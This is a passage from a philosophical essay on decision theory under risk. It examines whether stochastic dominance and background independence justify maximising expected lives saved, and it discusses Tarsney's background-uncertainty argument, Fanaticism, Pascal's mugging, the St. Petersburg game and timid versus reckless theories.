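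Z does not have to describe anyone's actual uncertainty. The bold response to an outbreak dominates the safe one only against a background with a scale of at least 1,216 lives, so Tarsney has to ask whether we really are that uncertain. For this proof, we only have to agree on how we would rank the two responses if we were that uncertain.

The proof never mixes one prospect with another, so it uses neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom nor continuity. It doesn't use completeness or transitivity either. It needs background independence in only one direction: if X + Z is better than Y + Z, X must already be better than Y, so adding a background cannot create a ranking. Tarsney's rule satisfies the other direction, because if X dominates Y, then X + Z dominates Y + Z for every independent Z. But it violates the direction the proof needs, because the gamble dominates the certain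 rescue against a wide background, although the rule leaves the two unranked without one. Tarsney can therefore accept the first three steps of the proof without accepting the fourth.

### When every prospect has a certainty equivalent

Pomatto and colleagues also prove a result that seems to go further. Suppose that every prospect X has a *certainty equivalent* C(X), a sure payoff that is exactly as good, and that C meets three conditions:

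- C(1) = 1.
- If X stochastically dominates Y, then C(X) is at least C(Y).
- If X and Y are independent, then C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y).

On prospects with all moments finite (the average of |X|ⁿ is finite for every n), the only such C is the expected value. The three conditions imply that C(x) = x for every sure payoff x. Take any ε > 0. X has a higher expected value than a sure payoff of E[X] − ε, so some background makes X dominate that payoff. The second and third conditions then imply that C(X) is at least E[X] − ε. By the same reasoning, C(X) is at most E[X] + ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, C(X) = E[X].

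The additivity condition is background independence in numerical form. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) derive it by replacing one prospect at a time. X is as good as C(X), so X + Y is as good as C(X) + Y, which is as good as C(X) + C(Y). *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) gives the same explanation for payoffs with several dimensions, namely that if a common independent risk never changes a comparison, it must add the same amount to both sides.

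Additivity alone does not imply risk-neutrality. Suppose a rescuer scores each prospect by its expected value minus 0.1 times its variance. This score is additive, because means add and so do the variances of independent prospects. But an even chance of saving 30 people then scores 15 − 0.1 × 225 = −7.5, which is worse than the certainty of saving nobody. Any positive multiple of the variance has this effect once the stakes are high enough. Pomatto and colleagues show that scores of this form, including the expected value itself, are the only additive certainty equivalents for someone who never prefers payoffs to be more spread out around the same mean. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) extends the result to prospects with a finite variance. Dominance then rules out all of these scores except the expected value.

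Unlike the short proof, the result about certainty equivalents implies that prospects with equal expected values are equally good, but it assumes much more. It assumes that prospects are ranked by their certainty equivalents, and this ranking is complete and transitive because any two real numbers are comparable. The assumption also excludes preferences so slight that any change in a sure payoff, however small, would outweigh them, which is much of what continuity excludes. We therefore can't cite this result as a derivation of expected value without completeness or continuity. Only the short proof avoids both axioms, and it applies only to prospects whose expected values differ.

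### What the proof leaves open about ties

If two prospects have the same expected value, no background makes either dominate the other. A ranking can leave all such pairs unranked and still satisfy dominance and background independence, so the two principles do not imply completeness.

Dominance and background independence do not imply continuity either. Suppose a rescuer ranks prospects by expected value and breaks ties in favour of the lower variance. The rescuer respects dominance, because a dominant prospect with a finite expected value always has the higher expected value. The rescuer also respects background independence, because an independent background adds the same amount to both means and the same amount to both variances. The rescuer prefers saving one life for certain to an even chance of saving two, and prefers that chance to saving nobody. Continuity would then require some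 mixture of saving one life and saving nobody to be better than the even chance of saving two. But every such mixture has an expected value below one life, so the rescuer ranks it lower.

That rescuer still satisfies von Neumann–Morgenstern independence. When two prospects have the same mean, the one with the lower variance also has the lower average squared payoff, and mixing both with a third prospect preserves that order. A rescuer who instead breaks ties in favour of the higher *third cumulant*, the average cubed deviation from the mean, violates von Neumann–Morgenstern independence. The third cumulant is positive when a prospect's unusually good payoffs lie further from the mean than its unusually bad ones. Third cumulants of independent prospects also add, so this rescuer satisfies background independence.

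Compare two prospects, with negative numbers for deaths. P saves two people with probability 1/3 and causes one death with probability 2/3. Q saves ten people or causes ten deaths, with equal probability. Both have an expected value of 0. The third cumulant of P is 8/3 − 2/3 = 2 and that of Q is 0, so P ranks higher. Now mix each half and half with an outcome in which 100 people die. Both mixtures have a mean of −50, and their third cumulants are

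- for P: ½(2 + 150 × 2) = 151
- for Q: ½(0 + 150 × 100) = 7,500.

The mixture containing Q now ranks higher, which violates independence. The ranking reverses because, once a prospect is mixed, its spread affects how lopsided the whole mixture is, and Q has by far the larger spread.

These freedoms matter very little in practice. A rescuer who breaks ties by variance can prefer saving one life for certain to an even chance of saving two, but must prefer the gamble if the chance of saving two rises from 0.5 to 0.500001. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if X and Y have equal means and X has the lower variance, some independent background Z makes Y + Z a more spread-out version of X + Z. So anyone who accepts background independence and thinks that spreading payoffs out around the same mean always makes a prospect worse must break ties in favour of lower variance.

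### Why the background needs large tails

The proof fails if we apply background independence only to prospects with a best and a worst possible payoff. The rescuer with utility 1 − exp(−n) values an even chance of saving three people at about 0.64 of a life, and so prefers to save one for certain. Because this utility is exponential, a bounded independent background changes both options' certainty equivalents by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This is also true of a normal background. For example, one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives lowers both certainty equivalents by 5,000 lives.

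No bounded background could make the gamble dominate, because the gamble would always risk a total below the lowest one possible with the certain rescue. The average of exp(−aX) is higher for the gamble than for the certain rescue when a is above about 0.48. If an unbounded background has a finite average of exp(−aZ) for such an a, multiplying both sides by that average preserves the inequality, so a rescuer with the corresponding exponential utility still prefers the certain rescue. That rescuer would have to prefer the gamble if it dominated, so the background can make the gamble dominate only if its lower tail is heavy enough to make the average of exp(−aZ) infinite for every such a.

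Mu and colleagues describe everything that is possible on bounded prospects. For a prospect X, the certainty equivalent under exponential utility is

−(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)].

A positive a represents aversion to risk and a negative a a liking for it. The formula approaches the expected value as a approaches 0, the worst possible payoff as a goes to infinity, and the best possible payoff as a goes to minus infinity. They prove that the certainty equivalents that respect dominance and add across independent bounded prospects are exactly these and their weighted averages. This is consistent with the result for prospects with all moments finite, because some of those prospects have tails heavy enough to make exponential certainty equivalents infinite. On that wider range, only the expected value meets both conditions.

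Exponential rescuers can therefore accept background independence if they refuse to rank large-tailed prospects, but this leaves them unable to make some obvious judgements. Against a Laplace background with a scale of three lives, a rescuer with utility 1 − exp(−n) assigns an expected utility of minus infinity to every option, and so cannot say that saving one person is better than saving nobody. Pomatto and colleagues point out that many standard distributions have large tails even though all their moments are finite and the probabilities of extreme values vanish exponentially. Someone who doesn't know how many people are alive elsewhere would need a good reason to think that their uncertainty could never take this form.

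### Is background independence a weaker assumption?

Both kinds of independence let us ignore what two options have in common. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom applies to events that exclude one another, such as drawing one of tickets 1 to 11 and drawing one of tickets 12 to 100 in the Allais choices, whereas background independence applies to parts of the world that exist together, such as the people in the water and the population of another continent.

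Neither principle implies the other. The square-root rescuer satisfies the axiom but not background independence. With nobody else alive, this rescuer prefers saving one person for certain to an even chance of saving three. If 100 other people are certain to survive, the rescuer prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is ½√103 + ½√100, or about 10.07, while that of the certain rescue is √101, or about 10.05.

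Conversely, a rule can satisfy background independence on bounded prospects but violate von Neumann–Morgenstern independence. Suppose a rescuer scores a prospect by averaging its expected value with its certainty equivalent under the utility function 1 − exp(−n). Saving one person for certain scores 1, and a 0.4 chance of saving three scores about 0.84, the average of 1.2 and 0.48. If we mix each option half and half with an outcome in which 100 people die, the possible disaster makes the certainty equivalents almost identical. The expected values are −49.5 and −49.4, so the option with the chance of saving three now scores higher. Mu and colleagues note that every genuine average of this kind violates von Neumann–Morgenstern independence.

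All the rankings below respect stochastic dominance.

| Ranking | vNM independence | Continuity | Background independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buchak, with r(p) = p² | No | Yes | No |
| Exponential utility (bounded prospects) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average of expected value and exponential certainty equivalent (bounded prospects) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected value, ties broken by lower variance | Yes | No | Yes |
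| Expected value, ties broken by third cumulant | No | No | Yes |
| Expected value, ties counted as equally good | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow any increasing utility function, but once we include large-tailed prospects, dominance and background independence allow only expected value, apart from ties. It would therefore be misleading to call background independence weaker just because it does without the usual axioms. It excludes much more than they do, so it needs at least as good a defence.

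### Egypt, the Indus Valley and two rescue teams

The natural defence is that distant facts we cannot affect should not matter to what we do here. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) adapts an old objection to the view that we should maximise average welfare. On that view, whether to have a child could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Similarly, whether the square-root rescuer should gamble on saving three people could depend on how many Egyptians there were. This dependence is hard to defend if every life adds the same value regardless of how many others there are.

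However, Wilkinson's own principle of background independence covers only backgrounds that are known for certain. Buchak's rescuer, with utility equal to lives saved, satisfies that narrower principle, because a known number of distant lives adds the same amount to every score. To cover uncertain backgrounds, Wilkinson imagines that we know little about the ancient Indus Valley but could remove our uncertainty with years of research. Suppose Buchak's rescuer begins with Tarsney's Laplace background, whose scale is about 167 lives. The gamble on saving three then adds about 1.5 to the score and the certain rescue adds 1, so the rescuer gambles. But if research revealed the exact number of distant lives, whatever it was, the gamble would add only 0.75, as it did without the background, and the rescuer would choose the certain rescue. Wilkinson finds it deeply irrational to make a judgement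 that we know we would reject whatever we learned.

Background independence also lets people decide separately without their choices combining into a dominated prospect. Suppose two rescue teams both use square-root utility and consider only their own operations. The first saves 10 people for certain instead of taking an even chance of saving 30 or none. The second takes an even chance of saving 100 or 129 instead of saving 110 for certain. Together they have an even chance of saving 110 or 139. If each had chosen its other option, they would have had an even chance of saving 110 or 140, which dominates. Mu and colleagues prove that, given continuity and a preference for higher sure payoffs, two people who choose independently among bounded prospects can always avoid dominated combinations only if they use the same additive certainty equivalent. The teams could coordinate instead, but that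 is often impractical. Teams with the same exponential utility avoid dominated combinations as well as risk-neutral teams do, so this argument supports background independence but not risk-neutrality.

### Objections from infinite expectations and from risk

In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) shows that the intuition about distant facts cannot be right in full generality. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. Prospect W saves two people if this happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. X and Y each have the same probabilities as W, but of saving one person fewer (one, three, seven, and so on), so W dominates both. An extra coin toss determines how X and Y relate to W. If it lands heads, X saves one person and Y saves one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Either way, X and Y together save exactly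 twice as many people as W. If distant facts never matter, two copies of W are better than X and W, which are better than X and Y. But X and Y together have the same result as two copies of W, so two copies of W would be better than themselves.

Russell's example does not refute the premise in the short proof, because its backgrounds are correlated with the local prospects and W has an infinite expected value. On prospects with finite expected values, ranking by expected value satisfies both dominance and background independence, so the two principles are consistent for those prospects. Russell questions the motivation for the premise. The idea that distant facts are irrelevant supports the unrestricted principle just as much as a restricted one, so if the unrestricted principle is false, we should trust that idea less.

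The Indus Valley argument has a similar weakness. It assumes that if one option is no better than another given each possible answer to a question, it is no better overall. Russell calls this Negative Reflection and shows that it can conflict with dominance when there are infinitely many possible answers. Let V be a prospect like X but independent of W. W dominates V. But once we learn how many people W saves, whatever the number, anyone who ranks ordinary prospects by expected value will rank V higher, because V's expected value is still infinite. Negative Reflection then implies that W is not better than V, which contradicts dominance.

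A defender can respond by ranking only prospects with finite expected values, where expected value also satisfies Negative Reflection. Anyone who wants to measure prospects with numbers needs some limit, because Fritz and colleagues prove that if we include every probability distribution, the only real-valued measure that respects dominance and adds across independent prospects assigns zero to all of them. The rescues fall well within the limit, since the proof needs only a Laplace background, which has a finite expected value. Still, nothing about Egypt or the Indus Valley explains why the principle should hold within that limit and fail beyond it.

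A cautious rescuer can reply more directly that anyone averse to risk in the total number of survivors has to consider that total. A small gamble adds little to the risk if the total is already very uncertain, so the rescuer should expect their ranking to change with the background. Buchak defends the Allais pattern in a similar way, by evaluating a prospect as a whole instead of part by part. Anyone who rejects von Neumann–Morgenstern independence for that reason is unlikely to find background independence compelling.

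The reply is less attractive here than it was for Allais's choices, because the payoffs are fixed. A person in the water gains as much from being saved whether the distant population is large, small or unknown, and it would be strange to tell them that their rescue depends on how much we know about the Indus Valley. But Buchak's rescuer agrees that the gain is the same and denies only that equal gains must lead to the same ranking when the surrounding risk is different. Additivity of value alone does not settle that disagreement. Others may accept the principle for ordinary rescues but doubt it because the proof applies however small the probabilities, and so favours tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

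## Where the positions part: tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

In the original rescues, every argument for maximising expected value supports the gamble on saving three people. The arguments start from different premises, but it hardly matters which premises we accept when the probabilities are moderate. The arguments support different choices when an option's expected value comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

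Long-run arguments are little help with such options. Suppose a project has a 1-in-10²² chance of saving an astronomical number of people. If a billion officials each took a million gambles of this kind, there would be only about a 1-in-10-million chance that any gamble succeeded, so a cautious official can't count on a success to make up for the losses. The argument from each person's chances is more helpful. If ten billion living people are at risk, saving one of them by lot gives each a 1-in-10-billion chance of survival, while a 1-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone gives each person ten times that. *Ex ante* Pareto therefore favours the long shot. But this argument assumes that the same people are at risk whichever option we choose, and the largest payoffs that philosophers discuss consist of future people who may never exist. The two arguments from stochastic dominance don't need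 that assumption, but they support different conclusions about these options.

### A small chance of saving 2,000 people

Tarsney considers a gamble that causes one death with probability 0.5, saves 2,000 people with probability p, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is 2,000p − 0.5 lives, so it beats doing nothing if p is above 0.00025. With the same Laplace background as in the ordinary example (s of about 167 lives), it dominates doing nothing only if p is above about 0.0030, twelve times higher. Just below that threshold, the gamble's expected value is about 5.5 lives, yet someone who rejects only dominated options may still refuse it. When the gamble could save only two people, they had to accept it before its expected value reached 0.005 of a life.

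To see where the 0.0030 comes from, take any total t in the lower tail of the background. The possible death makes a difference only if the background would just have reached t, and the chance of that is about 1/s times the chance that the background falls below t. Because the death has a probability of 0.5, it raises the chance of falling below t by about 0.5/s of its original value. Saving 2,000 people would make up nearly any shortfall, but it happens only with probability p. So p must be at least about 0.5/s, which is 0.0030 when s is 167. This threshold does not depend on the size of such a large payoff. If the gamble could save two million people, taking it would maximise expected value at any p above 0.00000025, but the threshold for dominance would still be about 0.0030.

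Tarsney proved a general limit of this kind, first calling it the Lower Bound Theorem and later the Necessity Theorem. For options O and P, let Δ(x) be the chance that O's local payoff is at least x, minus the same chance for P. Let Δ⁻(x) be the size of this difference where it is negative, and 0 elsewhere. If the background has density f, O can dominate P only if

max Δ(x) > max ∫ Δ⁻(t − y) f(y) dy,

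where the maximum on the left is over levels of local payoff x and the one on the right is over totals t. The left side is O's biggest advantage at any level of local payoff. The background averages O's advantages at different levels, and an average can't exceed the largest thing in it, so O cannot raise the chance of any total by more than this. The right side is the most that O's disadvantages take away from the chance of any total. If they take away more than O can add, there is some total that P has the better chance of reaching.

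In the example, the left side is p. The right side is half the chance that the background lies in its most likely one-life stretch, or about 0.0015. The theorem therefore excludes dominance when p is below 0.0015, although the true threshold is twice that. The theorem's threshold is lower because it assumes that saving 2,000 people always determines whether we reach the total, whereas at the centre of the background we would have reached it anyway half the time.

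Dominance can also fail while the expected value stays fixed. An even chance of saving two people or causing one death has an expected value of half a life. We can keep that value fixed by increasing the number of people the gamble might save and reducing the chance of success in proportion. With Tarsney's background, the gamble dominates doing nothing until it offers about a 0.0038 chance of saving 265 people, and it never dominates beyond that point.

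### One life against 10⁵²

Tarsney next compares saving one person for certain with a long shot that has a probability p of securing an astronomical number of lives and otherwise achieves nothing. Let B(t) be the chance that the background falls below t. Saving one person gets us to t if the background is less than one life short, which has a chance of B(t) − B(t − 1). The long shot gets us there if it succeeds and the background falls short by practically any amount, which has a chance of pB(t). In the lower half of a Laplace distribution, B(t − 1) is exp(−1/s) times B(t), so the long shot gives the better chance of reaching t only if

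p > 1 − exp(−1/s) ≈ 1/s.

In the upper half, the long shot meets the condition more easily, so it dominates saving one life if its probability of success is greater than about one over the scale of the background. Tarsney measures the scale by the width of the middle half of the distribution, about 1.4s for a Laplace, and finds that this rule of thumb holds to within an order of magnitude for other typical shapes. If the alternative is saving k people for certain, the threshold is about k/s. With a scale of 10⁹ lives, dominance can require us to give up saving one person for a long shot with a 1-in-a-billion chance of success, but to give up saving a million people only if the chance is about 1 in 1,000.

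The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Tarsney quotes, estimated that a civilisation originating on Earth might support 10⁵² future lives. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate is right, and that we can reduce the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. That gives us a 10⁻²² chance of securing 10⁵² lives, which is worth 10³⁰ lives in expectation. Bostrom's published figure for the expected number of lives is 10²⁰. Maximising expected value would require us to let one person die, or even a billion people, for the sake of this reduction.

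With a background scale of 10⁹ lives, dominance does not require us to choose the reduction over saving one person. The chance falls short of the threshold by a factor of 10¹³, and no increase in the payoff of 10⁵² lives would change that. The background would need a scale of about 10²² lives for dominance to require the reduction. But a project that raised the chance of securing those lives by 10⁻⁸ would dominate saving one life, and no amount of risk aversion about the total would justify turning it down.

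The threshold also protects against *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom's story of a stranger who promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet. Whenever you doubt the promise, the stranger increases the reward. People who maximise expected value can keep their wallets only if their confidence in the promise falls at least as fast as the reward grows. People who reject only dominated options can keep theirs as soon as their confidence drops below the threshold, however large the promised reward.

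Adding background independence removes the threshold. If the background had a scale well above 10²² lives, Bostrom's reduction in risk would dominate saving one person. The fourth step of the short proof then implies that the reduction is better whatever the background is. Tarsney can reject that step, which makes a large difference here because he then need not accept that the reduction is better when the background's scale is smaller.

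### Continuity and the St. Petersburg game

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines *Fanaticism* as the claim that, for any finite value and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some larger finite value such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the original value for certain. Background independence and dominance together imply Fanaticism. Maximising expected value also implies it if there is no limit to how many lives we might save.

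For prospects with finitely many finite payoffs, the axioms neither require Fanaticism nor rule it out. If we compare saving 10⁵² people, saving one and saving nobody, continuity implies that some chance of saving 10⁵² is too small to be better than saving one for certain. A risk-neutral rescuer agrees and draws the line at 10⁻⁵², but is still a fanatic, because Fanaticism requires only that for any given probability, however small, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. A rescuer whose utility from saving n lives is 1 − exp(−n) also satisfies all the axioms but is not a fanatic, because no number of lives has a utility above 1.

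Ordinary risk aversion doesn't prevent Fanaticism either. Considered without a background, a 10⁻²² chance of saving 10⁵² lives has an expected utility of 10,000 for the square-root rescuer, compared with 1 for saving one person. Buchak's rescuer, with r(p) = p², values the same chance at 10⁸ and saving one person at 1. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, however risk-averse the risk function is, Buchak's theory avoids these long shots only if utility has an upper limit.

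Continuity does rule out a payoff so good that any chance of it is worth a life. Wilkinson describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A chance of infinitely many good lives is better than the same chance of any finite number, so fanatics must fund the research no matter how small its chance of success. They therefore violate continuity if they count infinitely many lives as a possible payoff.

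We might hope to avoid this by considering only finite payoffs, but the *St. Petersburg game* leads to the same trouble. This is the prospect called W above, which saves 2ⁿ people if a coin first lands heads on toss n. The expected number saved is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every possible outcome is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who maximises the expected payoff would therefore strictly prefer the game to every one of its possible outcomes. They would give up saving a billion people in order to play, and if they then saved two billion, they would give those up for another turn.

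Suppose a rescuer has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing, and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value is still infinite, so this is better than saving one person for certain. The same is true of any chance of playing, however small, which violates continuity. An expected-utility maximiser has the same problem with any unbounded utility function, since we can choose payoffs whose utilities are at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. The square-root rescuer values the original game at only about 5.8 lives, and Buchak's rescuer values it at 3. But if the payoffs are changed to 4, 16, 64 and so on, both prefer the new game to saving any number of people for certain.

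Continuity is compatible with maximising expected value if we apply it only to prospects with finitely many outcomes. But if we apply it to every prospect we can describe, and keep dominance and the other axioms, utility must have an upper limit. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are then inconsistent with maximising the expected number of lives saved without limit.

The St. Petersburg game also separates the other views. Dominance and background independence together rank it above saving any number of people for certain, as expected value does. If we stop the game after n tosses, its expected value is n, so by the short proof it is better than saving n − 1 people for certain. The full game dominates this shortened one, so the result follows by transitivity. Dominance alone sets only a lower bound on how many certain rescues the game is worth. With Tarsney's Laplace background, the game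 dominates saving seven people for certain but not eight, and even a background with a scale of a billion lives raises that limit to only about 30. A rescuer with the bounded utility function 1 − exp(−n/1000) would exchange the game for saving 11 people for certain.

The table assumes that rescuers apply their utility functions to the total, including the background.

| Choice | Background scale s | Expected value without limit | Bounded utility | Dominance alone | Dominance and background independence |
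|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of saving 2 or causing 1 death, or do nothing | 167 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| 0.001 chance of saving 2,000 and 0.5 chance of causing 1 death, or do nothing | 167 | Gamble | Depends on the function | Either | Gamble |
| 10⁻⁸ chance of 10⁵² lives, or 1 for certain | 10⁹ | Long shot | Long shot | Long shot | Long shot |
| 10⁻²² chance of 10⁵² lives, or 1 for certain | 10⁹ | Long shot | Depends on the function | Either | Long shot |
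| St. Petersburg game, or 100 lives for certain | 167 | Game | Depends on the function | Either | Game |

Bounded utility and dominance alone allow the same choices here, although they differ over a series of choices. Dominance can also rank two games when expected value cannot. A St. Petersburg game that saves one extra person whatever happens dominates the original game, even though both have infinite expected value.

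### The case for long shots

Many people would intuitively reject Fanaticism. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. If people can't tell those chances apart, their reluctance to act on a chance of 10⁻²² may be weak evidence of what such a chance is worth. But if our intuitions are this unreliable, we have equal reason to distrust any feeling that a huge payoff must make up for a tiny chance.

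The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers a more principled objection, which Wilkinson also discusses. He argues that any decision rule must tolerate small errors, because people have limited time and computing power. So if we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore those with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson answers that the new rule must tolerate small errors too, which would let us ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. Wilkinson's answer seems right, because limited precision excuses mistakes about small probabilities without making those probabilities irrelevant.

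The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once, and that one life is too short for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when only one's own life is at stake, but that in ethics we should count the choices of everyone who faces similar decisions. This is a fair reply for chances of one in a thousand, but for chances of 10⁻²² it requires far more decision-makers than there are people on Earth, though Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many.

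The most direct argument for Fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that, on your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of receiving them.

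*Reckless* theories, in their terminology, rank the last ticket above the first, or would if the prizes were large enough. Recklessness is nearly the same as Wilkinson's Fanaticism. On *timid* theories, at least one exchange is not worth making, however much it increases the payoff. All other theories rank each exchange as an improvement but not the whole series, so they violate transitivity. The rescuer with utility 1 − exp(−n/1000) follows a timid theory. If the tickets save people instead of adding years, this rescuer accepts the first four exchanges and then has about a 0.996 chance of saving 10,000 people. They refuse the fifth, which offers a 0.995 chance of saving 100,000, and would refuse it even if it could save everyone who will ever live.

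Wilkinson concedes that someone might accept this as less strange than Fanaticism, and considers his other arguments stronger. One uses *Scale Independence*, the principle that multiplying all the payoffs in two prospects by the same positive number never reverses their order. The rescuer with utility 1 − exp(−n) violates it. They prefer a 0.9 chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but prefer saving ten for certain to a 0.9 chance of saving 20. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects Fanaticism must either violate Scale Independence or let tiny differences between prospects have absurdly large effects on their ranking. The cautious rescuer could answer that larger stakes are a good reason for more caution, so this argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already close to risk-neutral.

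### The costs of refusing them

Beckstead and Thomas's objections to timidity are harder to dismiss. Suppose a raffle gives us a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people. We can change it so that a winning ticket has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1 per cent chance of saving only 999. That looks like a large improvement. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a winning ticket has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and a 1 per cent chance of saving nobody. If each change is an improvement, transitivity implies that a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people is better than a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000. A theory that is timid about these payoffs is incompatible with that conclusion, so it implies that at some step a 0.001 chance of losing one more person outweighs a 0.099 chance of saving ten times as many.

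Timidity can also make our choices extremely sensitive to distant events. Consider the rescuer with utility 1 − exp(−n/1000), and suppose there is an even chance that 28,000 people will exist in another galaxy. The rescuer's first option has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹³ of creating 28,000 good lives here, and succeeds only if the other galaxy is empty. The second has a probability of 0.5 of creating 2.8 × 10¹⁶ good lives here, and succeeds only if the distant people exist. This rescuer prefers the first option, although the second offers a trillion times as many lives at a trillion times the probability. With 28,000 people already there, utility is so close to its limit that a 0.5 chance of any number of further lives adds less expected utility than the tiny chance of avoiding an empty universe. This example is an instance of a general argument by Beckstead and Thomas. The argument applies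 even to exponential utility, under which independent bounded backgrounds don't affect choices, because the distant lives here are correlated with success.

This dependence on distant facts is a serious drawback, but as Russell's example with the prospects W, X and Y showed, nobody who accepts dominance can make distant facts irrelevant in every case. The better objection is that timid theories violate the principle much more dramatically than they have to.

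We could try to avoid Fanaticism by ignoring every outcome with a probability below some threshold, but this would leave nothing to consider when all the outcomes were improbable, and whether an outcome counted would depend on how finely we described it. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea with *tail discounting*, which ignores the best and worst extremes of a prospect except to break ties. This respects dominance but violates continuity. Suppose we ignore the top and bottom 0.1 per cent of each prospect. The first prospect is an even chance of saving ten people or nobody. The second is the same, except that it includes a 0.05 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people instead of ten. The second is better, but only by the tie-breaker, so mixing in any further chance of saving nobody, however small, makes it worse than the first.

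Another defence of timidity is that value itself has an upper limit. Baker rejects this for theories that add up welfare, and reports Monton's remark that we can always consider one more orphan, whose well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. If payoffs are fixed by counting lives, any limit has to come from a very strong attitude to risk. Baker also considers people who are unsure which moral theory is true and maximise expected value across the theories they find credible. When the numbers are large enough, a theory without a limit will determine their choices, even if they have only a little confidence in it and their favourite theory has a limit. But this is also a reason to doubt that we should handle moral uncertainty by taking expectations.

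Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas show that it also conflicts with plausible dominance principles when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. The St. Petersburg game gives a sense of the difficulty, since the gamble is supposed to be better than every outcome it could lead to, which is strange. Beckstead and Thomas largely leave the third option, giving up transitivity, to others.

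In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) distinguishes refusing to be a fanatic from holding that we should always decline long shots. He argues that nobody can hold the second view in full generality while accepting three plausible principles: a minimal dominance principle, the principle that any outcome could be better or worse, and *acyclicity*, which forbids a series of options in which each is better than the one before and the first is better than the last. A raffle with a million numbered tickets shows how a general preference for near-certain gains can lead to such a cycle. One plan saves as many people as the number on the winning ticket. Another saves one more person than the first plan does, unless the last ticket wins, in which case it saves only one. If we prefer the second plan because it is almost certain to save an extra person, we can make the same change again, and after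 a million changes we are back at the original plan. But all these plans are equally good, because each has the same chance of saving any given number of people.

Tarsney recommends incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. He does not conclude that we must be fanatics, because the arguments for even a weak form of Fanaticism need more contentious premises. The dominance rule fits his recommendation well. Below the threshold, it does not rank a long shot against a certain rescue, so a rescuer may choose either.

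A more dismissive response is that theories of choice were never suited to such numbers. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post prompted by Beckstead and Thomas's paper, argues that we can set formal theory aside when it leads to paradox, as people did for most of history. That is reasonable advice for someone facing the devil, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to fund bed nets or work on extinction risk, who still has to compare a likely benefit with an unlikely one.

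### Whether agreement with expected value is a merit

Tarsney thinks dominance alone has the advantage of requiring us to maximise expected value in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. It still requires some long shots that most people would find fanatical, such as giving up one life for a 10⁻⁸ chance when the background has a scale of 10⁹. He does not see this as a problem, because he thinks the reasons for rejecting dominated options are much stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities. If dominance requires a strange choice, he takes that as a good argument for making it.

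Defenders of background independence can try the same reply, but their premise is less secure. A rescuer who cannot believe that one person should die for a 10⁻²² chance of anything can reject background independence without choosing a dominated option. This rescuer will count it against the short proof that it leads to the same conclusion as expected value about Bostrom's numbers. Someone who already finds it absurd that a rescue here should depend on the population of another galaxy will instead take the proof to show that long shots are better than they look.

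I would put little weight on whether an argument agrees or disagrees with our intuitions about extreme cases. We are confident that saving 1,000 people with probability 0.5 is better than saving ten with probability 0.51, and an argument about risk that could not support this judgement would be missing something. Nobody is as confident about probabilities like 10⁻²² and payoffs like 10⁵². The extreme cases are more useful for showing how much each premise commits us to, and the two arguments from dominance differ enormously in this respect. Dominance and a wide background provide almost all of what we need to justify maximising expected lives saved in hospitals and lifeboats. To justify maximising expected value at every probability, we need background independence or something equally strong, and we must also limit continuity to prospects that exclude the St. Petersburg game.

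## Whether background uncertainty is large enough, and whether it should count

On Tarsney's argument, a rescuer has to gamble only if their uncertainty about the rest of the world is wide enough and has large tails. A rescuer might not have such uncertainty, or might have it and still deny that the population of distant galaxies is relevant to whom they should save.

### Three arguments for large tails

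Without large tails, there is no limit on how much more likely one total can be than the next, and Tarsney thinks nobody could justify the confidence this involves. Far enough from the centre of the distribution, we would have to think the total value of the universe is vastly more likely to be just above −18,946,867,974,835 lives than just below, and be even more confident as the numbers grew, although none of our evidence bears on that comparison.

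The gamble that saves two people or causes one death can lower the chance of reaching a given total only where the background density rises by more than about 62 per cent per life (the factor of 1.618 from the Laplace calculation). So anyone who refuses the gamble because of some remote total has to claim to know that the density rises this steeply near it.

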